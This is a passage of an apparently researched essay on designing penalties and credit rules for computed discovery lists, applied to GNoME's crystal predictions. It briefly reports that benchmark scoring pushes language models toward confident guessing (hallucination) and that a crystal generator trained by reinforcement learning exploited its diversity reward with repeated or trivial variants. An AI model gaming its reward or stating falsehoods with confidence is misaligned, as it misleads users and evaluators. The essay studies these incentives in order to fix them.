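| Share audited | Penalty for a 50% threshold | Penalty for a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 3 | 19 |
| 10% | 19 | 99 |
| 1% | 199 | 999 |

A penalty of 9 units would not deter false claims if only 1% of entries were audited. An entry that the developer knew to be false would gain 1 unit 99% of the time and lose 9 units 1% of the time, for an average gain of 0.90 units. At that audit rate, such an entry would still gain on average under any penalty below 99 units.

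The penalties become so large because unaudited false entries keep their credit. If only audited entries can earn credit or incur a penalty, the claim threshold is *c*/(*b* + *c*) at any audit rate, and a penalty of nine times the credit is again enough to set it at 90%.

### Scaling the credit by a sample

Another way to avoid enormous penalties is to check a random sample of the list and apply the result to the whole list. The share of true entries in the sample, *q*, estimates the list's precision. The simplest rule multiplies the number of entries, *N*, by *q*.

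This rule sounds strict, but it doesn't discourage padding. *Nq* is just an estimate of the number of true entries, so a false entry earns nothing and costs nothing. In the invented search, the full million would earn 19,400 units and the careful list of 10,000 only 9,500. A deterrent needs either a second multiplication by *q* or an explicit penalty:

| Entries listed | *Nq* | *Nq*² | *N*(*q* − 9(1 − *q*)) |
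|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | about 9,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 14,500 | about 10,500 | −35,000 |
| 100,000 | 18,500 | about 3,400 | −715,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 19,400 | about 400 | −8.8 million |

With *Nq*², adding an entry raises the credit only if its chance of being true is more than about half the list's current precision. Because the credit is never negative, this rule is easier to use for something like professional recognition. The last column has the same average effect as checking every entry with a penalty of 9.

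Sampling makes the credit noisy. If 95% of the 10,000 entries are true, the credit estimated from a sample of 100 averages 5,000, with a standard error of about 2,200. A sample of 1,000 reduces the error to about 700. Checkers also have to draw the sample after the developer has fixed the list, or the developer could prepare the entries they will check.

Whether scores can fall below zero also matters. Suppose the lowest possible score is zero and a developer submits a list of which 85% is true. A sample of 100 entries has a 5% to 6% chance of containing at least 91 true ones, which would earn the list credit. Otherwise the developer loses nothing, so submitting the list is worthwhile.

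### Controlling the false discovery rate

Statisticians faced a similar problem in studies that test many hypotheses at once. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Anyone who tests 1,000 useless chemicals and counts every p-value below 0.05 as a discovery will report about 50 false discoveries.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false discoveries among all those announced:

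$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

Here *R* is the number of announced discoveries and *V* is the number of those that are false. One of their examples is screening chemicals for new drugs, where researchers want many candidates but too many false leads would burden the next phase.

Their procedure for *m* hypotheses and a target rate of *α* is short:

1. Put the p-values in order, from the smallest to the largest.
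2. Compare the *i*-th p-value with *iα*/*m*.
3. Find the last one in the order that is at or below its limit.
4. Announce that result and all those before it.

They applied it to a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, which had made 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. With a target of 5%, the first six p-values and their limits were:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
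| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |

None of the later p-values met its limit, so the procedure accepts four results. The fourth is the difference in deaths. The older Bonferroni method limits the chance of making even one error. It applies the same limit, 0.0033, to every p-value and would have accepted only three results.

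With a million candidates and a target of 10% false discoveries, a list of 10,000 discoveries would need p-values of at most 0.001. If about 980,000 of the candidates are false, about 980 of them will have p-values that low by chance, just under 10% of the list. The limits on p-values also become stricter as the number of candidates grows, so adding hopeless candidates makes it harder for the good ones to qualify.

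That protection depends on *m* counting every hypothesis tested. Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the set of hypotheses is fixed in advance. If a team tested a million candidates but reported only the best 20,000 and set *m* to 20,000, every limit would be 50 times too high.

The original proof also assumes that the tests are independent. If they are, the false discovery rate is at most the target multiplied by the share of hypotheses with no real effect, according to *Multiple testing* (2026). *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) explains that the guarantee also holds under a certain kind of positive dependence, but the rate can be substantially higher under other kinds of dependence. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli controls the rate under any dependence by dividing the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. For a million tests this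 sum is about 14.4, so a 10% target shrinks to 0.7%. The variant may be more cautious than most users need, since *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) notes that it is hard even to construct numerical examples in which the original procedure fails.

Shared errors are a concern for crystals. For example, a program with the wrong energy for fluorine gas can misjudge every fluorine-rich candidate. The false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical repetitions, so a method can meet its target and still occasionally produce a list that is mostly wrong.

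A more basic obstacle is converting a computed energy into a p-value. This requires knowing how often unstable compounds get energies that low, and estimating that requires many compounds whose stability has been established independently. A p-value for novelty would be even harder to calculate, because there is no obvious distribution of results to expect when a compound is already known.

### Testing a party that gains from approval

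False discovery rate control takes the hypotheses as given, but companies choose which products to submit for testing, and a lenient test encourages them to submit worse ones. In Bates, Jordan and colleagues' *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a "principal", such as a drug regulator, relies on evidence from an "agent", such as a drug company, that knows more about the product and wants it approved.

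In the main example, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective, although the test has not changed. Cutting the approval rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would make their trials unprofitable again.

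Bates and colleagues applied the same calculation to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. If the rule requires two successful trials, testing a placebo is unprofitable unless approval is worth about $80 billion or more. If one success in two trials is enough, a company testing a placebo would gain $444 million on average from a $10 billion market. They note that this second rule is looser than the agency's usual practice.

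Their solution ties the size of the reward to the evidence. The agent chooses a reward rule from a menu, pays the cost *C* of the trial, and receives a licence to earn at most an amount that depends on the result. The menu may contain only rules under which an ineffective product earns no more than *C* on average. If *E* is the reward divided by *C*, this condition is

$$E\ge 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[E]\le 1\ \text{ if the product is ineffective}$$

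Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value, and a large one is evidence that the product works. A simple example is a payment of 20 times the cost if the product passes a test that 5% of ineffective products pass, and nothing otherwise. On average, an ineffective product returns its cost (0.05 × 20 = 1), while one with an 80% chance of passing returns 16 times its cost. Bates and colleagues prove that menus of this kind, and no others, give the best worst-case result to a regulator who has no idea how many applicants are bluffing.

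E-values also help with long lists. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof that an e-value version of Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests.

A company risks its own money on a clinical trial, but adding an entry to a computed list costs almost nothing. The organiser of a discovery list could put developers' money at risk by asking for a deposit on each entry. If the deposit is 9 units and the organiser pays 10 for each entry that passes a reliable check, an entry with a 90% chance of passing breaks even on average. The gains and losses are the same as with the earlier credit of 1 and penalty of 9, but the developer pays in advance, so nobody has to collect a fine later.

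An agent may also exaggerate. Suppose that a company states the size of its product's effect before the trial, and that its reward is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit the stated effect than no effect. If it states *m*, the true effect is *μ* and the measurements have a known spread of *σ*, the average reward is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{m\mu}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This increases with *m*, so any company with a real effect gains by overstating it. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) constructs reward rules that keep ineffective products unprofitable but give the highest average reward for stating the true effect. The rules require that a verifiable experiment follows the report and that agents care only about their average payoff. Ramdas considers manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle" this way.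 A developer who both generates the crystals and calculates their energies could therefore defeat such a contract, so someone else would have to do the checking.

### Scoring that rewards abstention

Language-model benchmarks usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The penalty for a false claim is therefore zero, and a model scores best by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

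"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the penalty lets one model adapt to different thresholds and lets evaluators compare its error rates across them.

Some benchmarks use another language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues warn that it may mark a wrong answer as correct. The audit formula also applies here if *a* is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches. If it catches 80% of them, a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 11.5 instead of 9.

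The team tested the proposal in a later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models from 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

| Model | Usual accuracy | With the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With the safeguard |
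|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy as usually measured, so a developer competing on that measure would leave it out. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score. This is good evidence that the scoring rule can determine whether a precaution looks worthwhile. The experiment didn't train any model on the new score, so it doesn't show how using that score as a reward would change a model.

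### Overconfident systems

A threshold works as intended only if the system's probabilities are accurate. In the same experiment, when the stated rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. With a penalty of 3, answering makes sense only when a model is more than 75% confident, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of its answers were right.

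Suppose 10,000 candidate discoveries are each rated 95% likely to be true, but only 80% of them are. A developer who trusts the ratings would list them all and, with a penalty of 9 points for each false entry, score −10,000. The penalty would not keep the false entries off the first list, but it would give the developer a strong reason to correct the ratings before the next one. In reinforcement learning, the correction might go too far, because a model that loses points on nearly all its early claims may learn to make no claims.

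Developers can measure overconfidence by checking some entries at each level of confidence, but they have to draw those entries from the final list. A search through a million candidates tends to select those with overly favourable predictions. For example, Prakash and colleagues' generator moved towards lithium–oxygen compounds because the energy model made them look too stable. Probabilities that are accurate for a random candidate can therefore be much too high for the selected ones.

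### Late and disputed verdicts

Researchers usually get credit for a discovery when they announce it, but it may take years to find out whether the claim is true. The A-Lab team announced its results in November 2023 and corrected them in January 2026. By the time a claim is found to be false, the start-up that made it may have closed or the researcher may have moved on. The audit formula can account for this risk if *a* is the chance that the author of a false entry is ever penalized. If that chance is one-half, a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 19, even if someone eventually checks every entry.

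Drug regulation has the same weakness. Bates and colleagues point out that a company with an accelerated approval can sell its drug while the regulator is still reviewing it. Withholding credit until the review is finished avoids the problem, but it makes honest developers wait.

Wrong verdicts set a limit on how strict a penalty can be. If checkers wrongly reject a share *r* of the true entries, a true entry is worth on average

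$$(1-r)b-rc$$

The expected score for claiming a true entry reaches zero when *r* = *b*/(*b* + *c*), which equals 1 − *t*. If the penalty is set for 90% confidence and 10% of true entries are wrongly rejected, a developer therefore gains nothing on average by claiming even an entry it knows to be true. Crystal identification can be less reliable than that. The A-Lab team and its critics disagreed about most of the reported compounds, partly because they meant different things by "made". Anyone setting a large penalty needs to define beforehand what counts as a true entry, and should probably give undecided cases neither credit nor penalty.

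### Long shots worth listing

A high threshold also excludes improbable entries that would be very valuable if true. A candidate with a 10% chance of being an excellent battery material may deserve a test more than one with a 95% chance of being another unremarkable alloy. If both earn a credit of 1, a penalty of 9 excludes the battery material. Raising its credit to 100 lowers its threshold to 9/109, or about 8%, which keeps it on the list.

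Risk can deter people from submitting good entries even when the average payoff is positive. Bates and colleagues note that their contracts still keep out bluffers who dislike risk, but may also keep out some companies with effective products. Very large penalties make this problem worse. With a 1% audit and a penalty of 999, an entry with a 95% chance of being true is worth 0.5 units on average but carries a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 999. A company with 10,000 such entries can absorb a few losses. A small laboratory with one entry might reasonably withhold it, so rare audits with huge penalties favour large submitters.

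One way to keep long shots on the list is to score a stated probability instead of a yes-or-no claim. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard method for rewarding forecasts, a developer who states the probability *r* earns 2*r* − *r*² if the entry is true and loses *r*² if it is false. The average score is

$$2pr-r^2$$

which is highest when *r* equals the real probability *p*, where it comes to *p*². In the invented search, the 10,000 best candidates would earn about 9,000 units, the 80,000 candidates with a 5% chance would earn 200, and the 900,000 hopeless ones would earn less than 1 unit between them. The developer could list them all honestly and gain almost nothing from the padding. Multiplying each score by the entry's importance would give valuable long shots more weight, but someone would have to estimate that importance before anyone had made the material.

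## Paying less for variants of known things

A penalty for false claims does not discourage claims that are true but trivial. A developer who earns one unit per correct entry would still want to list every stable formula among the 25,000 or so that come from mixing three rare earths in one known compound. An organiser can weaken this incentive by giving smaller rewards for entries that resemble others on the list, or by rewarding only the information an entry adds to what chemists already know.

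### One credit per family

The simplest rule groups similar entries into clusters and gives one unit of reward per cluster, so the 25,000 formulas would get 1 unit in total. This removes the reason to pad the list, but also the reason to look for a second member of a cluster, which might be more useful than the first. A gentler rule gives 1 unit for the first member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A cluster of 15 would then get 3.3 units, and the cluster of 25,000 about 10.7.

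Clustering, like structure matching, can link very different crystals through a chain of small steps. Xie and colleagues proposed a measure for drug molecules that avoids this problem, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) explain in *The Vendi Score*. It is the size of the largest set of entries in which every pair is less similar than a threshold, which someone still has to choose. If A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, the measure is 2 regardless of their order.

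### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to work without a threshold. It adapts a measure from ecology, the effective number of species, which is lower than the plain number if a few species dominate. For a list of *n* entries, the calculation is:

1. Give every pair of entries a similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
2. Arrange these values in an *n* by *n* table and divide them all by *n*.
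3. Calculate the table's eigenvalues, *n* numbers that add up to 1. A family of near-identical entries produces one large eigenvalue and many tiny ones.
4. Combine them into

$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the *i*-th eigenvalue. The score is *n* if no two entries have anything in common and 1 if they are all identical.

Suppose that 15 compounds differ only in which rare earth they contain, and that 15 other crystals resemble nothing else on the list. If any two of the variants have a similarity of 0.9, their table has one eigenvalue of 0.907 and fourteen of 0.0067. The scores for several similarities are:

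| Similarity between variants | The 15 variants alone | All 30 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.7 |

At a similarity of 0.9, the variants count as 1.7 discoveries instead of 15. But adding them to the 15 unrelated crystals lowers the score from 15 to 10.2, because one family now makes up half the list. A developer paid by this score would leave out the variants even if they were correct and useful. The organiser could instead base payment on the highest-scoring selection from the list, which here scores about 16, although that selection would be hard to find in a long list.

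*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores with different "orders". A higher order gives more weight to the largest groups. Order 0 gives no discount for near-copies, so the same 30 entries, with a similarity of 0.9, still score 30. They score 10.2 at order 1 (the original Vendi score), 4.5 at order 2 and 2.2 at infinite order.

Long lists also take a lot of computation to score. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), scoring time generally grows with the cube of the number of entries, and the similarity table for GNoME's 384,870 crystals would have 148 billion cells. Friedman and Dieng give a shortcut for entries that are each summarised by a short list of numbers. If similarity is the inner product of two such lists, the time grows only in proportion to the number of entries.

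### Choosing the similarity scale

The Vendi score leaves the definition of similarity to the user, and this choice can reverse the result. Negishi and colleagues measured separate distances for structure and composition in their zinc oxide comparisons. If similarity is 1 minus the distance, the Vendi scores for two of their pairs are:

| Pair | Structure only | Composition only | Both combined |
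|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc oxide in two arrangements | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Zinc oxide and gallium nitride in the same arrangement | 1.23 | 1.98 | 1.91 |

The combined distance gives composition a weight of 0.78 and structure 0.22. Negishi and colleagues chose these weights so that the two parts would contribute equally across a standard test set. They suggest that structural novelty may matter more in a search for materials with particular mechanical properties.

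Their graded measures of uniqueness and novelty, first posted in 2025, apply such distances to a whole batch:

$$\text{uniqueness}(x_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(x_i,x_j),\qquad \text{novelty}(x_i)=\min_{y}\,d(x_i,y)$$

*d* is the distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, the $x_j$ are the other crystals in the batch, and *y* runs through the training data. Neither measure needs a cutoff, and the order of the crystals doesn't matter. But a large distance can mean that a crystal is implausible. Of the five crystals from the generator CDVAE that scored highest for novelty, one failed a basic chemistry test and three more were predicted to be unstable. So a check that the entry is true has to come before any discount for similarity.

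Scoring a list by the average distance between its items also does little to discourage repetition. Friedman and Dieng show that this average becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a list is made up of equally large, unrelated families, doubling the number of families from two to four raises the average from about 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the average only from 0.990 to 0.995. The Vendi score doubles in both cases.

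This weakness became visible when Negishi and colleagues used their measures as a reward. They trained Chemeleon2 with different rewards and generated 10,000 crystals from each version:

| Reward | Different compositions | Crystals with the commonest composition |
|---|---|---|
| Chemeleon2's original reward | 6,807 | 37 |
| All-or-nothing S.U.N. score | 4,067 | 611 |
| Graded S.U.N. score | 287 | 900 |
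| Graded score, uniqueness raised to the 10th power | 1,980 | 147 |

With the graded score, the model generated 900 crystals with the formula CsHg₅, or about 14 in each training batch of 160. If those 14 were identical, each one's average distance to the rest of the batch would be only about 8% lower than if it had no copies. Raising uniqueness to the tenth power increases that reduction to almost 60%, which explains why it helped. After this change, the three most common compositions all contained actinium, so the reward for diversity had not stopped the model from using an element that gives easy but impractical variants.

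Negishi and colleagues suggest another cause. The reward compared crystals only within a batch, so the model lost no reward by repeating them in the next batch. Anyone assigning credit for a published list has to compare each entry with the whole list.

### Paying for added information

Description length can replace similarity as the measure of how new an entry is. It is the number of bits needed to specify the entry, given what is already known. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among *m* of them takes log₂ *m* bits. The developer earns credit only for the bits that known structures and substitution rules don't supply.

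Take a known yttrium compound in which any of the 15 elements from lanthanum to lutetium can replace the yttrium. The calculation needs some coding assumptions:

- Developer and organiser share a database of known structures and the rule that these 15 elements can replace yttrium.
- All 15 are equally likely.
- The list names the known compound and the site once, at the start of the family. Picking one of the 245,944 entries in ICSD takes about 18 bits.
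- The organiser can calculate the small changes in cell size and atomic positions, so they cost nothing.

Each variant then costs log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits.

A new structure needs a longer description. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, counted 2,984,146 combinations of symmetry and site types for cells of up to 20 atoms. Choosing one takes 21.5 bits if they are equally likely. Each distinct site can hold any of 103 elements, which takes 6.7 bits, and each free measurement takes 6.6 bits if the code distinguishes 100 possible values. The total is

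$$L_{\text{new}}\approx 21.5+6.7\,s+6.6\,p$$

for *s* distinct sites and *p* free measurements. Without symmetry, a crystal with *N* atoms in its cell has 3*N* + 3 free measurements, according to Oganov and Valle (2009) in *How to quantify energy landscapes of solids*.

| Entry | Sites | Measurements | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rare earth in the known structure | – | – | 3.9 |
| A new structure as simple as table salt | 2 | 1 | about 42 |
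| A new structure with 10 atoms and no symmetry | 10 | 33 | about 308 |

Adding up the bits for every entry would still reward padding. The 15 variants would score 59 bits in total, more than one simple new structure. Specifying one formula in the family of 25,000 takes 14.6 bits, so the whole family would score about 366,000 bits, as much as 8,800 simple new structures.

The organiser should therefore pay according to the length of the shortest description of the whole list. "Every mixture of three rare earths on these sites" describes the large family in one line. If only some of the mixtures are stable, recording a yes or no for each adds at most 25,000 bits, and fewer if a simple rule predicts the answers. By the same method, the organiser would pay for at most 15 bits for the 15 variants.

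### Pauling's rule of parsimony

An efficient code gives the shortest descriptions to the most common patterns, so a code for crystals should reflect which patterns are common in real crystals. In 1929 Linus Pauling published five rules for ionic crystals. The fifth, the rule of parsimony, is that a crystal usually has only a few essentially different kinds of constituent. In table salt, for example, every sodium atom has the same surroundings.

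The rule is a tendency with many exceptions. George, Waroquiers and colleagues (2020), in *The Limited Predictive Power of the Pauling Rules*, tested about 5,000 known oxides and found that around 70% obeyed it, meaning that each kind of positive ion had only one type of surroundings. Even a compound of two elements can break it. In one form of gallium oxide, some gallium atoms have four oxygen neighbours and others have six. Song, Law and Cheng tested a related numerical limit on inequivalent sites and found that 81.6% of 5,297 experimental structures satisfied it, in a sample not limited to oxides.

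Energy calculations suggest a reason for the tendency. Oganov and Valle generated many possible structures for several compounds and compared their energies with a measure of order. Of the 967 structures for magnesium oxide, the one with the lowest energy was also the most ordered. *Data-driven relationship of atomic structure and physical properties* (2021) reports that most of the 1,000 structure types with the most members have fewer than six distinct sites, with two or three the most common.

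However, simplicity does not always mean high symmetry. *The rule of four* (Gazzarrini, Cersonsky and colleagues, 2023) found that known compounds are unusually likely to have a multiple of four atoms in their smallest cell, and that these compounds tend to have low symmetry and loose packing. A code that assigned a low probability to every such crystal would fit the experimental record badly.

The rule also points to a problem with rewarding discoveries by the bit, which gives complicated crystals more credit because their descriptions are longer. Picking out one of the 391,000 or more ordered versions of the mixed sodium salt takes about 18.6 bits, almost five times as many as a new rare earth. To prevent this excess credit, the code has to describe the mixture once and give no credit for a particular ordering without evidence that it survives in a real crystal. Parsimony is better used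 to set the standard of proof. A crystal with many kinds of site is less likely to be real, so it should need stronger evidence before it earns credit.

### Duplicates, substitutions and the rest

A rough version of such a charge can already be computed. In June 2026 Negishi and Walsh sorted crystals from five generators by whether simple substitution could have produced them. All five generators had learned from MP-20, the standard set of Materials Project crystals. The procedure for each generated crystal was:

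1. Compare it with all the training crystals. If one matches, it is a duplicate.
2. Otherwise, look for training crystals with a similar arrangement of atoms or the same symmetry and types of site, whatever their elements.
3. Rank these by how different their elements are from those in the generated crystal. The scale places elements that often replace each other in ICSD close together, and the distance between two elements runs from 1 to 102.
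4. Take the best three from each search, swap in the new elements and let the atoms settle, using a fast learned model for the energies.
5. If one of the results matches the generated crystal, it is substituted. If none does, it is unmatched.

Negishi and Walsh generated 10,000 crystals with each model and kept those that passed a chemistry test and lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. The last column of the table combines the shares into a score that counts a duplicate as 0, a substituted crystal as 0.1 and an unmatched one as 1. The 0.1 is roughly the ratio of 3.9 bits to 42 bits.

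| Source | Duplicate | Substituted | Unmatched | Credit per 100 crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% | 25 |
| WyckoffTransformer | 26.6% | 59.7% | 13.7% | 20 |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% | 19 |
| Crystalite | 29.6% | 60.5% | 9.9% | 16 |
| DiffCSP++ | 28.7% | 63.0% | 8.3% | 15 |
| MP-20 test crystals | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% | 15 |

The usual novelty test counts everything except duplicates, so Chemeleon2 would lead the generators with 92 out of 100. With reduced credit for substitutions, it scores 19 and MatterGen leads. Chemeleon2 is the only one of the five that Negishi and Walsh describe as trained by reinforcement learning to avoid duplicates. It has the fewest duplicates but the most substitutions, as one would expect if the training rewarded variants as much as new structures. The table doesn't compare the same model before and after that training,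 so this evidence is only suggestive. The ranking also depends on how much credit a substitution earns, and Chemeleon2 leads again above about 0.38 units.

The last row shows why the penalty should not be read as a measure of how badly AI performs. The test crystals come from the same database as the training data, and they include a larger share of substitutions than the output of any of the generators. Negishi and Walsh connect this with the long practice of finding compounds by replacing elements in known ones. A penalty that gives the generators little credit would therefore also undervalue much ordinary chemistry.

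The models had not run out of possible structures to propose. The training set covers only 4.76% of the cubic arrangements that symmetry allows, yet all of MatterGen's cubic crystals had a match. Atoms may not adopt every arrangement that symmetry allows, but ICSD contains at least 43 cubic ones that are in neither the training data nor MatterGen's output.

The classification is fairly robust to the matching tolerance. Making the tolerances four times stricter raised MatterGen's unmatched share only from 18.9% to 23.1%. A bigger weakness is that some unmatched crystals are still simple variants of known structures. One was a known structure with a nickel atom removed, and another was two known structures stacked together. A code that covered such changes would describe either crystal in a few bits. The comparison also covers only the 27,136 training crystals, so an unmatched crystal could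 be a variant of one recorded elsewhere.

### Small changes, complex crystals and different codes

An important discovery can have a short description. Lithium cobalt oxide, the cathode material in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, has the same structure type as a sodium iron oxide, NaFeO₂. Specifying the replacements for both metals takes about 13 bits, even if each can be any of 103 elements, so under the charge it would count for less than a third as much as a simple new structure. Such cases matter because, as Cheetham and Seshadri noted, most breakthroughs have come from known compounds.

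This is a strong objection to using description length as the only reward. It is weaker if the organiser rewards usefulness separately, for example by giving credit when a variant beats the best measured value of some property. The 14 other variants in its family would still receive almost no credit.

A real crystal may also need a long description. Oganov and Valle cite a high-pressure form of boron, a pure element, whose atomic sites differ so much that electric charge moves between them. A strict limit on complexity would have rejected this structure, but a higher standard of proof would only have delayed its acceptance until the evidence was good enough.

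The number of bits depends heavily on the code. Negishi and Walsh cite an estimate of about 10 billion chemically plausible four-element compositions. A code that treats them all as equally likely needs 33 bits for each, including one that needs 3.9 bits under the rare-earth rule. The number of bits needed for atomic positions is just as uncertain. A 32-atom cell of magnesium oxide has 99 free measurements, which take about 660 bits at the precision used above. But neighbouring atoms constrain each other, and Oganov and Valle estimated that about 12 independent numbers are enough to map the structures they had found, which would take about 77 bits.

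Information theory guarantees that description lengths under two general-purpose codes differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described, but that number can be far larger than the 3.9 bits at stake for one variant. The organiser therefore has to publish the code and its substitution rules before developers submit their lists. A developer who could influence the rules afterwards would gain by leaving out those that shorten the descriptions of its own entries.

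## Applying the penalties to the published lists

Nobody applied these penalties to GNoME's list before its release, but later studies give enough figures to estimate how each would have affected the 384,870 entries that Cheetham and Seshadri examined. Some penalties remove an entry, while others leave it partial credit because it may still describe something new.

| Penalty | Error it targets | Entries removed or discounted | How sure the figure is |
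|---|---|---|---|
| Remove exact duplicates | One crystal listed twice | 1,178 to 1,313 (0.3%) | High |
| Exclude promethium, actinium and protactinium | Compounds that almost nobody can make or use | 18,138 (4.7%) | Exact count, but excluding them is a judgement |
| Also exclude technetium, neptunium and plutonium | The same, with a weaker case | 23,529 (6.1%) | Exact count, more doubtful judgement |
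| Discount ordered versions of disordered compounds in ICSD | Known substances in altered form | About 2,800 (0.7%) | A lower bound |
| Discount near-duplicates | Small variations on a known arrangement | Over 38,000 (10%) | Moderate, because the test ignores the elements |
| Discount entries whose extra sites vanish when similar elements share a label | False order | About 92,000 (24%) | Rough, from small samples |
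| Discount entries predicted to be disordered | False order | About 308,000 to 323,000 (80% to 84%) | Low, because it rests on one classifier |
| Credit only new structure types | Variants of known types | About 339,000 (88%) | Moderate, because false order can create apparent new types |
| Give no credit until someone has made the compound | Predictions without a sample | All but 184 to 736 (over 99.8%) | High for early 2023 |

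Kurlin's group counted the duplicates and near-duplicates, and Cheetham and Seshadri counted the radioactive elements. Yamazaki and colleagues searched the ICSD for disordered counterparts. Song, Law and Cheng gave similar elements a shared label, and Jakob and colleagues built the classifier. The last two rows use totals from Merchant and colleagues.

The most certain penalties are among the smallest. Removing exact duplicates and entries containing any of the three scarcest elements would have left at least 365,419 entries, or 95% of the list.

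### Discounting disordered entries

If 80% to 84% of the entries are disordered, about 61,600 to 77,000 remain. These percentages are estimates from a classifier run on a later, larger release, so the share on the original list could differ.

The shared-label test discounts far fewer entries, leaving about 293,000, but it misses some kinds of false order. Given sampling error alone, the number it discounts could be anywhere from about 80,000 to 105,000. The evidence doesn't show which test's estimate is closer to the true number, but even the smaller estimate is about 70 times the number of exact duplicates.

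The two ends of the classifier's range also correspond to two penalties for false claims. This assumes that its probabilities are accurate and that a "true" entry is one whose atoms are ordered as listed. If the penalty equals the credit for a true entry, a developer gains on average only by listing entries with more than a 50% chance of being ordered, which are the 61,600. A penalty of 0.43 credits lowers the threshold to 30%, which 77,000 entries exceed. If 16% to 20% of the entries are ordered, listing all of them loses credit on average once the penalty exceeds 0.19 to 0.25 credits. A mild penalty would therefore have been enough to discourage listing everything, if someone could check the entries.

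The table discounts disordered entries rather than removing them because they may still be new compositions. About 9% of GNoME's formulas, or some 34,600, were already in at least one of the 55 databases in the MateriaViva collection. Even if all of those belonged to entries predicted to be disordered, at least 273,000 of the discounted entries would have formulas that aren't in any of the databases.

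Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 5,000 GNoME entries. Only 3.6% had the same set of elements as a formula recorded in ICSD since 1980, but 76.8% had the same proportions as one when the researchers ignored which elements were involved. The novelty is mostly in the choice of elements, though the sample may overstate it because these entries may not be typical of the full list.

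How much credit to give a new mixture is a separate choice. The whole list would receive between about 94,000 and 108,000 credits at one-tenth of a credit per mixture, the rate used earlier for substituted crystals.

### Combining the filters

It is tempting to multiply the remaining shares, but that assumes the filters are independent. If a list has *N* entries and two filters remove *A* and *B* of them, the number left lies between two limits:

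$$N-A-B\ \le\ \text{entries left}\ \le\ N-\max(A,B)$$

The lower limit applies if no entry fails both tests, and the upper limit if every entry that fails the smaller filter also fails the larger one. For the three scarce elements and predicted disorder, the limits are:

| | 84% disordered | 80% disordered |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 43,441 | 58,836 |
| Complete overlap | 61,579 | 76,974 |

Together, the two filters leave about 43,000 to 77,000 entries. Multiplying would give 58,700 to 73,300, a narrower range than the evidence supports.

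The overlap may well differ from chance. The classifier flagged all but one of the ten entries that Cheetham and Seshadri drew at random, and the exception was Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈, an actinium compound. Jakob and colleagues note that ICSD contains very few compounds of actinium and its neighbours, so the classifier's predictions for them have little basis. If it tends to miss disorder in actinium compounds, the overlap is small and the total is nearer the lower limit. Promethium could increase the overlap, because it is a rare earth and rare earths mix easily.

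If the shared-label test replaces the classifier, the same method gives 275,000 to 293,000. The choice of disorder test therefore affects the result far more than the overlap does.

### Rules that would have caught the A-Lab's errors

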